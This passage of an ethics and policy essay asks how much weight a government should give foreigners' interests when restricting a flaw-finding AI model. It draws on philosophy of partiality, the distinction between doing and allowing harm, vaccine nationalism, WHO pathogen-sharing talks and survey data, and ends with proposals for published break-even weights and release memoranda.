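Caney rejects the claim that equality matters only within a coercive state. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a discussion at Pomona College, brings out another problem with Nagel's version. If citizens owe each other equality partly because they are responsible for their laws, the subjects of a monarchy or dictatorship would seem, perversely, to have a weaker claim to it because they have less say. An authoritarian government would then also have less reason than a democratic one to put its own people first.

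### Acting for the citizens

Officials often defend putting their own country first by pointing out that voters choose them, taxpayers pay them, and they promise to serve the country. The American diplomat George Kennan wrote in 1985 that a government is an agent, not a principal, and that its primary obligation is to the interests of the society it represents. If this were their only obligation, officials could give no weight to foreigners or their hospitals, just as a company's lawyer gives none to its competitors.

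The problem with the agency argument is that agents get their permissions from the people they act for. Suppose the residents of a village own the only fire engine in the district, and a house just outside the boundary is burning with people inside. The residents would be wrong to keep the engine at home to avoid scratching it, and hiring a fire chief with orders to think only of the village wouldn't make it right. Similarly, if citizens may not give a foreigner's interests less than a tenth of the weight of their own, they can't authorise a government to do it for them. If they may, the reason has to come from one of the other arguments, and the agency argument adds nothing.

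Officials, as agents, are restricted in what they can give away. A finance minister who sends public money abroad without permission may wrong the taxpayers, even if the taxpayers themselves ought to have been more generous. This is a serious point about foreign aid, but it has less force when a government restricts the release of a model, because the model usually belongs to a company that wants to sell it. Officials who allow the sale aren't giving away anything taxpayers own.

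The comparison with lawyers also depends on both sides having a lawyer, since Goodin notes that only then may lawyers press their clients' cases as hard as they can. Foreign hospitals have no such representative when another country's officials decide who gets a model. Their own governments can protest, but a poor country with nothing to offer in return has little influence. Some theorists conclude that every government is also a trustee for humanity, which would give officials direct duties to foreigners. One can reject that idea and still accept that appointing an official doesn't cancel duties the citizens already had.

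### Realism

Realists would consider much of this irrelevant. Many of them claim only that states do pursue their own interests, which may explain a government's behaviour but can't justify it. Some go further and say that a state is entitled to do so, or even obliged to. A realist can follow Thomas Hobbes and argue that justice doesn't exist without a common power to enforce it, so nothing a state does to foreigners is unjust. Hans Morgenthau, a leading American realist, thought that a government has a moral duty to secure its nation's survival and must not sacrifice it to abstract principles.

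On a Hobbesian view, nothing between states is unjust, so the government may withhold the model regardless of how much it values foreigners' interests. But a rival that steals the model's weights or attacks the country's hospitals then does nothing unjust either. The government therefore cannot use this view to argue that it is entitled to its lead.

Morgenthau's view is more plausible but covers fewer cases. Most people, including many impartialists, would accept that a country facing destruction may do things that would otherwise be wrong. This might justify withholding a model that would let an enemy disable the country's defences. In the test case, however, the rivals already have an equally good model. By releasing its own, the country gives up a head start on repairs, some intelligence and some bargaining power, but it doesn't need any of these to survive.

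A realist might answer that small advantages add up and that no state can know in advance which ones it will need. This is true, but a government could use the same reasoning to justify sharing nothing with anyone, including its closest allies.

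## Does that entitlement extend to leaving foreigners in greater danger?

The arguments for favouring compatriots mostly concern whom a government may help first. The philosopher Thomas Pogge accepts that priority, but he holds that special ties only add to what we owe the people close to us and can't reduce what we owe everyone else. A father owes his daughter an education that he doesn't owe the neighbours' children, but taking her to school doesn't entitle him to drive faster past their house. *The bounds of nationalism* (Pogge 1996) concludes that the priority governments may give their own citizens is limited in scope.

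Philosophers call duties not to harm people negative duties, and duties to help or protect them positive duties. On Pogge's view, nationality can affect only the positive ones. A government that withholds the flaw-finding model may therefore give foreign hospitals less weight than its own if it merely fails to help them, but not if it harms them. Even when it only fails to help, the arguments for partiality hardly support a weight below a tenth.

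Pogge also thinks that rich countries wrongly describe much of what they do as merely failing to help. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, Pogge (2004) objects to Singer's comparison with a drowning child because the passer-by had nothing to do with the child's falling in, whereas rich countries' governments negotiated the rules under which poor countries trade. He cites a finding that rich countries' tariffs on manufactured goods from poor countries were on average four times those on goods from other rich countries. Corruption at home may explain why some poor countries do worse than others, but bad trade rules can make all of them poorer, just as a bad teacher lowers the whole class's marks even if ability explains the differences between students.

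Whether such rules harm poor countries depends on what the rules are compared with. A country may be worse off than under fairer rules but better off than with no trade at all. The same difficulty arises with the flaw-finding model. A foreign hospital denied access is worse off than if it had access, but no worse off than if nobody had built the model.

### Failing to help, or doing harm?

Many philosophers therefore look at how a person's behaviour is connected to the harm. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, imagines a mountain rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. The rescuer may drive past a third man who is about to be crushed by a boulder, because stopping would cost the other two their lives. But if the boulder blocked the road, it would be wrong for the rescuer to push it onto the third man to get through. One man dies and two live in both cases. Philippa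 Foot, who began the modern debate, explained the difference by asking whether the person starts the events that lead to the harm or only lets them continue.

Withholding a model that was never offered abroad looks like driving past someone who needs help. Suppose a government's own laboratory built the model and no foreigner has ever used it. If criminals attack foreign hospitals, the government has neither sent nor armed them. It has only failed to help, so it may give its own people some priority.

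Most models, however, belong to companies that want to sell them, so a government that forbids the sale stops someone else from helping. The philosopher Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a category of its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. He considers it no worse than allowing harm, all else being equal, but worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who interferes. A government could reply that it has authority over what its companies export, as it does with weapons. That authority may entitle it to decide, but it still has to take into account the people its decision leaves without help.

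**Withdrawing access after foreigners have come to rely on it** is harder to classify. *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) discusses a firefighter who puts a safety net under someone jumping from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper, but McMahan thinks that if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the jumper die. On his test, removing protection counts as merely allowing harm if the person removing it also provided it and it either needs their continuing effort or hasn't started working yet. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

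A hosted model needs the company's computers and staff every day, so a company that stops serving foreigners is withdrawing its own aid. By McMahan's test, it only allows the harm that follows. A government that orders an unwilling company to stop did not provide the aid, so it resembles the enemy more than the firefighter. But McMahan accepts that people can act as a team or on one another's behalf, which would cover a company and a government that agreed on the withdrawal. An open model running on a hospital's own machines needs nothing further from its developer, so anyone who disabled that copy from abroad would count as doing harm.

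Samuel Rickless suspects that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that anyone who moves the net merely allows harm. Woollard answers by giving both people the same motive. A man who moves his own net to save his wife declines to help the jumper, but if he takes the jumper's net to save her, he harms the jumper. But Woollard also notes that many people would call it murder if he moved his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat. Similarly, a government that cuts off foreign hospitals for a little extra bargaining power shouldn't expect much sympathy just because the aid belonged to its own country.

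Withdrawing a model can also leave people worse off than if they had never been offered it. Suppose a hospital's engineers used to repair 60 of every 100 flaws. With a foreign model, the hospital repairs 90 and lets most of the engineers go. When it loses access, it repairs only 20. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing, partly because a person who is left to die loses only what the other person's help would have provided. That reason applies to 30 of the 70 lost repairs, because they depended on the model. It doesn't apply to the other 40, which the hospital would still be making if it had never been offered the model.

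Giving customers enough notice to rehire the engineers would avoid most of this additional harm. The June 2026 withdrawal came without notice, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few foreigners can have given up other protection for it. The same order would do far more damage to customers who had built their defences around a model for two years.

**A danger the withholding country created** gives foreigners the strongest claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Staying silent is worse than failing to rescue a stranger, though it isn't a second poisoning. Jason Hanna's comparisons suggest how much worse it is. The poisoner should warn the victim even if this means leaving five other people to drown, but may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning in time.

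A government is in a similar position if criminals attack foreign hospitals with a tool stolen from one of its agencies, as happened with EternalBlue. If the government has a model that could find and repair the flaws the tool exploits, withholding it from other countries is like keeping quiet about the tea. The criminals share the blame, and a government that guarded the tool carefully is less at fault than one that didn't. Even so, the government helped put the hospitals in danger, so it owes them more than it owes other strangers in need. That duty is weaker if the attackers use an open model that one of the country's companies published legally, since the government only permitted the release.

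McMahan ended his article with doubts about the whole distinction. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in a human life. Anyone who shares this doubt can count foreigners' losses however they came about.

### Why one weight is not enough

The formula W = N + wF gives the same weight to a loss the government causes as to one it fails to prevent. In the original example, the country gains 10 units and foreigners lose 100. Someone might think the government may keep a model it built itself and never shared, but may not attack foreign hospitals for the same gain and at the same loss to foreigners. The first judgement requires w to be below 0.1, and the second requires it to be above 0.1.

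The government needs separate weights to make both judgements:

W = N − hD − aA

Suppose withholding the model scores 10 − hD − aA, where D is the harm the country does to foreigners, A is the loss it fails to prevent, and h and a are the weights on each. D and A total 100 units. Suppose also that h is 1, so nationality makes no difference to harm, and a is 0.05. If the country never offered the model, all 100 units belong in A, and withholding scores 10 − 5 = 5. If 40 of the units come from foreigners' reliance on access that the government then cut off, those 40 belong in D, and withholding scores 10 − 40 − 3 = −33. The government should release the model if D exceeds about 5.3, so the classification matters more here than the exact value of a.

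Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. In *Cosmopolitanism*, Pogge similarly suggests that unfulfilled human rights might count for more when an institution's rule requires or authorises the shortfall than when the rule merely fails to prevent it. An order forbidding a company to sell to foreign hospitals would then weigh more heavily than a decision not to subsidise the sale.

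Even a weight of 1 on harm may be too low. A government could still do 9 units of harm abroad to gain 10 at home, and the rescuer could still push the boulder, since two lives outweigh one. Warren Quinn argued that if others may injure a person whenever they gain more than the person loses, that person's body in effect belongs to the community. People who agree with him need a constraint that rules out seriously harmful options before the government compares the rest. The constraint would protect citizens too, because a government may not kill one citizen to save two others.

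Separate weights also make a government more willing to withhold. Suppose it would gain 10 units by letting a company publish a dangerous model that criminals would use to do 100 units of harm abroad, and enabling harm has a weight of 0.5. Publication scores −40, while withholding a defensive model that would have prevented 100 units of harm scores 5. The patients face the same attacks in both cases. McMahan's doubt is hardest to dismiss here, because an official who allows the attacks by withholding the defensive model keeps a clean record without protecting the patients.

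### Risks that nobody can avoid

A government seldom knows that its policy will hurt anyone, so a constraint on harm must also cover the risk of harm. The obvious objection to banning all such risk is that it would rule out ordinary activities. Suppose 100,000 voyages leave a country's ports each year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone abroad. No sensible person would ban any of them, yet together they have about a 10 per cent chance each year of killing someone. Like any cap on single decisions, a limit on the risk of each voyage would let these risks add up.

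Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible, because almost everything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh answers by considering whether an action raises anyone's risk as judged beforehand. A trip to the shops may lead to someone's death in a century, but it doesn't predictably worsen anyone's prospects. This answer doesn't excuse an official who publishes a model that tests show to be useful for attacks, because the release predictably worsens many people's prospects.

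The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more useful test. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows exposure that is part of a fair system of risk-taking from which the exposed person also benefits. A country's ships and aircraft put foreigners at a small risk, but foreigners also benefit from trade and air travel. Keeping a software flaw secret for 90 days while its maker prepares a repair could pass this test if every country followed the same practice. Leaving a foreign hospital exposed to more attacks to strengthen a country's own bargaining position would fail, because the hospital gets nothing in return.

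### The rule against cross-border harm

International law has its own version of the duty not to harm foreigners. It began with a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in the American state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal let the smelter keep operating but ordered limits on the fumes and compensation for damage, so the rule still allowed an industry that posed some risk.

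In its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, said that a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent hazardous activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. The state should assess the risk before it authorises an activity, notify countries that might suffer, and consult them about an acceptable solution. The objection to absolute limits doesn't defeat this duty, because it requires states to take proper care rather than guarantee that no harm will occur.

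The International Court of Justice strengthened the rule in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, that the standard of care is stringent, and that a state can breach that duty by failing to regulate private companies. The court also refused to excuse states merely because many countries emit greenhouse gases and the damage is hard to trace to one of them. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but courts and governments take them seriously.

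A government that fails to regulate a dangerous AI developer is in a somewhat similar position, but the 2001 articles cover only harm through an activity's physical consequences, and they never became a treaty. A model causes this kind of harm only if a criminal decides to use it, whereas fumes drift across a border by themselves. The closest legal work concerns cyberattacks. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, published by a group of international lawyers in 2017, says that a state must take care not to let others use computers on its territory for operations with serious consequences abroad. Britain, among others, has questioned whether this is binding law. The argument for extending such a duty to AI is strongest for a hosted model that a government knows criminals are using, since the government can still have it switched off.

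None of this would require a government to share the flaw-finding model. Criminals elsewhere carry out the attacks, and the rule does not require states to rescue each other's hospitals. It applies mainly to dangerous releases and to dangers a country created itself. Because the legal duty is only to avoid causing harm, most of the test case remains an ethical question.

### Residents first, but not forever

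The Covid-19 pandemic raised the question of how long a country may put its own people first. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) rejected both unlimited national priority and complete impartiality. Under their proposed rule, called fair priority for residents, a government may keep the vaccine doses it needs to reduce deaths among its residents to a non-crisis level, as long as it also takes reasonable public-health measures. After that, it must do its part to reduce deaths abroad.

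They set the threshold at the death rate of a bad influenza season. Societies take steps against influenza but don't close schools or declare an emergency, so they already treat this much risk as part of normal life. The benchmark has the advantage that governments did not choose it to suit their vaccine policies. The number of doses needed to bring deaths down to that rate depends on evidence about the disease.

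Emanuel and colleagues rejected four reasons a country might give for keeping more vaccine: that it developed the vaccine, that it taxed its people to pay for it, that it wanted to end economic and social burdens, or that it had controlled the disease badly by other means. Cécile Fabre, a co-author, said in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that living together under the same state is a more plausible basis for priority than shared nationhood. The rule therefore covers foreign residents.

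Other philosophers put the limit elsewhere. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *vaccine nationalism striking the balance* (2021) describes a proposal that a country should share doses once it has vaccinated its health workers, its elderly and other vulnerable people. Lie and Miller (2021), in *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine*, argue that governments have a right and a duty to serve their citizens first, but that doing so is unethical without a properly funded effort to supply everyone else over time. *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* reports a similar "limited nationalism" from Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan, who think duties to humanity don't automatically outweigh duties to one's own community. Actual purchases went beyond most of these limits. Hassoun (2021), in *Against vaccine nationalism*, noted that Canada had secured enough doses to vaccinate its population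 nine times over. Some of the excess arose because governments ordered from several makers before knowing which vaccines would work, but that is no reason to keep the surplus afterwards.

Just above the influenza threshold, a country may keep a dose that would save one resident even if it would save ten people abroad, but just below the threshold it has to share. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* calls this type of rule the most permissive reasonable standard of national priority, so the threshold is better read as an upper limit than as a recommendation to use every dose at home until it is reached.

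The rule also doesn't account for broken promises. In March 2021, as infections rose, India held back exports from the Serum Institute, the main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. India was soon far above any influenza benchmark, so fair priority for residents would have let it keep the doses. But many African countries had planned their vaccination campaigns around those doses, and some of their loss came from having relied on them.

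Applied to AI, the rule would let a government keep a model to itself only as far as needed to reduce attacks at home to a tolerable level. Sharing a model, unlike sending vaccine doses abroad, leaves it available at home unless computing power is scarce. The government would therefore need some other reason why sharing makes its own people less safe. One possible reason is that attackers can study a repair published by foreign engineers to learn about the original flaw, then exploit that flaw in systems that haven't installed the repair. Another is that the model, unlike a vaccine, might leak to people who would use it for attacks.

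Suppose one of these reasons applies, and a wave of AI-assisted attacks raises a country's serious break-ins from the usual 10 a month to 40. If repairs made with the model lower the number by 5 a month, the country may keep the model to itself for six months, until break-ins return to normal. If it may keep the model only until hospitals and power companies are protected, it might have to share after two months. If foreigners lose 10 units a month while they wait, they lose 40 more units under the first rule than under the second.

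Break-ins are a much less stable benchmark than influenza. Attackers keep improving, so a government could say after six months that the emergency continues. The condition about reasonable measures helps prevent this, because a country that hasn't installed repairs can't use the resulting attacks to justify more time. The rule also excludes gains from spying on unprotected foreigners or bargaining over access, because neither makes a resident's risk more tolerable.

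### Withholding from below

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). More people were dying of the virus there than almost anywhere else, and scientists needed the samples to track mutations and prepare vaccines. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. Poor countries were supplying viruses free of charge while rich countries reserved the vaccines.

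Indonesia's refusal to share samples left foreigners in greater danger to benefit Indonesians, and withholding a flaw-finding model does the same for the country that has it. But Indonesia asked for a fair share of what others made from the samples, and could resume sharing once it got one. A rich country that keeps a model to stay ahead can't offer such terms, because sharing would end the advantage it wants. Pogge's criticism of unfair global rules also gives Indonesia a better excuse than the rich country has, since those rules had left Indonesians with little other leverage.

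The excuse has limits, because a pandemic would also have killed people in other poor countries that had not designed the system, and slower research threatened Indonesians too. Indonesia had not created the virus, so refusing a sample was closer to failing to warn than to poisoning. But giving a warning takes little effort and a pandemic could kill millions, so the tactic was defensible only as a brief means of reaching an agreement. It eventually helped to produce one in 2011, when WHO's members adopted a framework under which manufacturers who receive influenza samples promise benefits in return, such as a share of their pandemic vaccines.

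The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half as donations. But members left the detailed rules for an annex, and they can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. They missed their May 2026 target and extended the negotiations by up to a year.

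Much of the dispute is about genetic sequences, the data that describe a virus. Companies can now design some vaccines from a sequence without handling a sample. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to this data. Developing countries would then have to share sequences without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, since nobody could tell which companies owed them anything. Once a sequence is published, the country that supplied it can't take it back if a company refuses to share the benefits, just as a developer can't take back open weights.

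The September round brought positions closer but produced no consensus, according to Ramakrishnan's report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. After another two weeks of talks in November, members again committed to finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Governments will still be negotiating, twenty years after Indonesia's refusal, what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous virus.

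## Who should set the weight, and how can a claim of national interest be checked?

The moral arguments rule out some weights on foreigners' interests but leave a wide range, and someone has to choose among them. In a democracy, voters have the best claim to do so. They give something up when their government helps foreigners, they live with the results, and they can dismiss officials who get it wrong. On this view, an elected government should give foreigners' interests the weight its citizens would give them. An official who thinks that weight is too low should try to persuade the public rather than quietly use a higher one.

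This doesn't make the voters' weight morally right, since electing officials doesn't cancel duties the voters already had. The argument also gives little support to a government that nobody elected. And it requires officials to know what weight their citizens would choose, which is hard to find out.

### What weight do voters use?

One way to estimate how much weight a government gives to the welfare of foreigners is to look at its foreign aid. *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) does this for the United States. A government that wants its aid budget to do the most good should keep giving until, by its own standards, the last dollar does as much good at home as abroad. If one more dollar would raise welfare 2,000 times as much in Ethiopia as in the United States, and the American government still gives no more, it seems to count an Ethiopian's welfare at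 1/2,000 of an American's.

In 1998, American aid came to $33 per American. A world income tax that counted everyone equally would have sent abroad about $16,400 per American. From this gap, Kopczuk and colleagues calculate an average weight on foreigners of 0.16. The weight is 0.82 for the French, 0.08 for Poles, 0.0035 for Indians and 0.0005 for Ethiopians. A dollar does more good in a poorer country, so not giving it there implies a lower weight. The ranking therefore doesn't show which nationalities Americans prefer. The weights also depend on how strongly the calculation favours equality. A milder preference for it raises the weight on Indians nearly sevenfold, to 0.0235.

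The calculation gives the same result for a government that doesn't care about foreigners and one that expects its aid to be wasted. If only 5 per cent of aid to Ethiopia reached its intended recipients, the weight on Ethiopians would be 0.01 instead of 0.0005. Kopczuk and colleagues prefer waste as the explanation, and treat the low weights as a measure of how much waste the United States must be assuming. They also cite research showing that where aid goes depends much more on political and strategic considerations than on poverty. A government with such motives isn't trying to do the most good with its aid, so the amount it gives is weak evidence of how much it cares about foreigners.

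Asking people directly gives a much higher number. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) uses a Gallup survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two strangers with the same standard of living, one chosen at random from their own country and the other from anywhere in the world. They could keep none of the money. On average, they allocated 37.5 per cent to the stranger from anywhere in the world.

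If extra money loses value as quickly as in the equity-weight example, with ε at 1, the implied weight on foreigners is 37.5/62.5 = 0.6. With ε at 2, it is 0.6², or 0.36. Few people may hold a weight close to the average. Across all the survey's questions, which also compared strangers with relatives, friends and neighbours, half of the decisions were equal splits and 15 per cent gave the more distant person nothing.

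The interviewers asked half of the respondents to do what they thought was morally right, and this hardly changed the answers. People who favour their compatriots therefore mostly seem to think it is right to do so. That makes 0.6 a better candidate for a democratic weight than it would be if respondents saw their choices as a weakness.

Surveys about actual policies also find considerable concern for foreigners. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) analyses one survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries and others of 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. The smaller surveys described a worldwide carbon price that would fund an equal payment to every adult on Earth, and told respondents what the plan would cost a typical person in their country. 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans supported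 it. Support among Americans fell by 11 percentage points when they first read a list containing more arguments against the plan than for it.

These percentages can't be converted into a weight, because people may support the plan to protect their own country's climate. When respondents described the plan's advantages and drawbacks in their own words, about a quarter mentioned the environment and only about a tenth mentioned poverty. Another question comes closer to measuring the weight. Fabre's *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) surveyed 12,001 people in eleven rich countries and found that 45 per cent said they stand up for all humans or all sentient beings when they vote, compared with 32 per cent who chose their fellow citizens.

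In the flaw-finding case, a government should release the model if its weight on foreigners is above 0.1. The average weight from aid and the survey weight are both above 0.1. But if all the foreigners who needed the model were Indians or Ethiopians, a government using the weights from aid would withhold it.

### Why aid and surveys disagree

Waste could explain part of the difference. If Americans really give foreigners a weight of 0.6, an average aid weight of 0.16 would mean that only about a quarter of aid does any good, which is pessimistic but believable. For Ethiopia, the same calculation would mean that less than a tenth of one per cent of aid does any good, which is too low to be believable.

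People may also expect something different from their government than from themselves. Cappelen and colleagues asked whether the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than elsewhere. Even the groups most willing to share a windfall with distant strangers agreed, on average, that it should.

Others would give more if conditions were met. In the surveys by Fabre and colleagues, 62 per cent wanted their country to increase its aid, but only 17 per cent wanted this unconditionally. Of those who set conditions, 73 per cent wanted to be sure that the money would reach people in need, and 48 per cent wanted other rich countries to give more too. An international plan meets the second condition, which helps to explain why it is more popular than aid from one country alone.

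Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about foreigners, or know that voters care more about other things. Fabre found that the median respondent underestimated support for the worldwide carbon plan in their own country by 16 percentage points. But in answer to open questions at the start of the survey, people worried most about the cost of living, and almost nobody named global inequality as a neglected issue. A government that ignores foreigners will therefore lose few votes, even if most voters would prefer that it didn't ignore them.

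The survey weight is probably a better guide than the weight from aid for a decision about an AI model. Corrupt officials can steal aid money, but they can't easily steal a repair to a hospital's software, so the low weights from aid may mostly reflect a risk of theft that doesn't arise here. However, none of these surveys asked about AI, or about attacks that a country's own policy had made more likely. Someone who would give a foreign stranger 37.5 per cent of a windfall might be much less willing to leave that stranger's hospital exposed to attack.

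### People without a vote

Even a perfect measure of the weight voters favor would leave out the views of the people who lose most. In the flaw-finding case, foreigners lose 100 units and have no vote, while the citizens who choose the weight gain 10 if they choose a low one. Many theorists of democracy think everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, a view known as the all-affected principle. Goodin's version covers anyone a decision might possibly affect, according to the notes to Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). The philosopher Nancy Fraser would include only people subject to the institution that makes the rules.

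A defender of national self-government can reply that, on Goodin's version, almost everyone would vote on almost everything, so no government could answer to a definite group of people who can remove it. Fraser's version avoids this problem but may not help the hospital, because an export order binds the company that owns the model, not the company's foreign customers. These are good reasons not to give foreigners a vote, but they don't justify ignoring what foreigners say.

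Benvenisti, an international lawyer, proposes something between a vote and silence. He compares a modern state to a small apartment in a crowded high-rise, where what one family does affects the others and nobody can move out. Governments should therefore act as trustees for humanity as well as for their own people. Benvenisti's own summary for *AJIL Symposium* (2013) gives three grounds for this:

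- People can't run their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape them and they have no say.
- Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently.
- The Earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

The duties he derives are modest. A government must consider foreigners' interests, let the people it affects speak, and accommodate them when this does its own country no harm or, in a catastrophe, even when it does some harm. It may still give its own citizens priority. Releasing the flaw-finding model leaves the country 10 units worse off, so unless the attacks amount to a catastrophe, the government could listen to the foreign hospitals and then turn them down. The duty to help when helping does no harm would rarely matter, because it would only settle choices between options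 that are equally good for the country. The duty to listen would matter more, because officials would at least have to hear how large the foreign loss was.

Empires once used the idea of trusteeship to justify ruling conquered peoples, as a text from Tel Aviv University recounts. Benvenisti answers that his version limits powerful states instead of licensing them to interfere abroad. A harder objection, based on self-government, is that no court can make a government give foreign hospitals a hearing, though an ordinary trustee does answer to a court. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion supports his theory in several respects. The opinion does use the phrase "trustees of humanity", but in discussing what the present generation owes to later ones.

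Future people, at home and abroad, have no vote either. Leaving them out can change the result even for a government that ignores foreigners. In the original example, withholding the model brings the country 30 units of benefit and 20 of harm. If counting later generations raises the total harm by half, the country's share rises to 30 and cancels the benefit. But if the country's lead also lasts for generations, the benefit should grow too, so officials have to estimate whether the harm or the lead will last longer.

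The discount rate often determines how much weight future harm gets, without anyone noticing. At the 35 per cent annual rate in Commey's analysis, harm ten years from now counts for about 3 per cent as much as harm today. Defenders of self-government can fairly say that a world government would have the same difficulty, since future people couldn't vote for it either. Only today's voters can protect future people, and only if they know what discount rate their officials use.

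### Whose interest is it?

Officials can also describe something as the national interest when it mainly benefits a party, an agency or a company. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that the June order against Anthropic followed a public clash over military use of its models. It argues that export controls and model reviews can make people safer, but that officials can also use them to discipline companies they regard as uncooperative. It also notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, which helps protect American networks. A government could have other reasons for such a cut, but the cut is hard to reconcile with a claim that protecting those networks justifies restricting foreigners.

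Companies have similar temptations. One company may want a restriction because it keeps customers dependent, and another may want an open release to make a competitor's product worthless, as Commey notes. Either can tell officials that national security is at stake.

Suppose 12 of the country's 30 units are extra profits for one company, which can charge customers at home more because the restriction keeps out a competitor. Those customers lose what the company gains, so the extra profits don't benefit the country as a whole. Without them, the country gains 18 units from the restriction and loses 20, and even a government that ignores foreigners should reject it. Capture is therefore mainly a reason to check the estimate of the national gain. It doesn't show that foreigners should count for more, and an international body could be just as vulnerable to lobbying.

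Secrecy makes these errors harder to catch, as with the unpublished order of June 2026. Officials have good reasons to keep some estimates secret, because announcing that rivals lack a capability could help them work out what to steal. But the weight given to foreigners reveals nothing about weapons or spies. Publishing a weight of 0.05 might embarrass a government by offending its allies, but it would not be dangerous. A government could publish the weight and the method, show the secret estimates to legislators or judges with security clearance, and release the estimates once they are out of date.

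### Putting the decision on paper

The simplest check is to publish each option's effects on the country and on everyone else. American officials have at times reported separate national and global figures for the damage from carbon emissions. For the flaw-finding model, suppose officials also consider a short head start, in which the country's own hospitals repair their systems before anyone else gets the model. This option would benefit the country by 6 units and harm foreigners by 12.

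| Option | Effect on the nation | Effect on foreigners | National ranking | Global ranking | Best if the weight on foreigners is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full restriction** | +10 | −100 | 1 | 3 | below 0.045 |
| **Short head start** | +6 | −12 | 2 | 2 | between 0.045 and 0.5 |
| **Release** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | above 0.5 |

The last column shows break-even weights, so readers can apply whatever weight they think is right. The head start is best at 0.16, the average weight from aid, and release is best at 0.6, the survey weight. Officials could make the full restriction look justified at any weight up to 0.1 by comparing it only with release. But the head start is better than the restriction at any weight above 0.045, so officials should always compare a restriction with the best alternative.

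Officials should publish a range for the break-even weight because it is so sensitive to the estimated national gain. If the gain before subtracting harm at home could be anywhere from 20 to 40 units, the break-even weight for the restriction against release ranges from 0 to 0.2. A single precise figure would let officials hide an optimistic guess.

An expiry date on a restriction would force officials who want to renew it to produce fresh evidence that rivals still lack a substitute. Annual reviews of secret software flaws already work a little like this, but a year is far too long when open models are only months behind. Renewal can also become a formality, and a rival that knows the expiry date may wait for it.

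Consulting allies before a restriction takes effect would give some foreigners a voice and bring in facts that officials lack, such as how many hospitals depend on the model. But allies have reason to exaggerate their losses, and consulting more people makes leaks more likely. Allies also can't speak for everyone. In the earlier example, only 30 of the 100 units of foreign loss fell on allies, so a government that asked nobody else would miss the other 70. If there is time, the government could also take written comments from foreign users and from organisations that work with hospitals in poor countries.

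Commey proposes a release memorandum that would put much of the evidence in one place. It should state the period the decision covers and the groups it affects. For each group, it should estimate the chance of having the capability with and without release, and give evidence of how effectively the group would use it for attacks or protection. With his illustrative rates, a one-year memorandum would report that 61 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would find a substitute if the model were restricted.

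The memorandum also lists events that would reopen the decision before the next generation of models:

- A foreign developer publishes comparable weights.
- Running a model becomes much cheaper.
- Someone removes the model's safeguards.
- Defenders fail to install the protection they promised.

Commey reports an AISI estimate that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with a leading closed model at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek open model. A restriction that made sense when only rich attackers could afford a substitute may no longer make sense at the lowest of these prices.

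Such a memorandum would have been useful in June 2026 because officials would have had to list the Chinese open model that could already find the flaws in Amazon's report, or explain why it didn't count. But Commey designed the memorandum for a planner who favors no country. A government would also need to state how the gains and harms divide between home and abroad, and how much weight it gave to each. Otherwise it could complete the memorandum accurately without revealing that it had ignored the effects on foreigners.

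### When nobody knows the right weight

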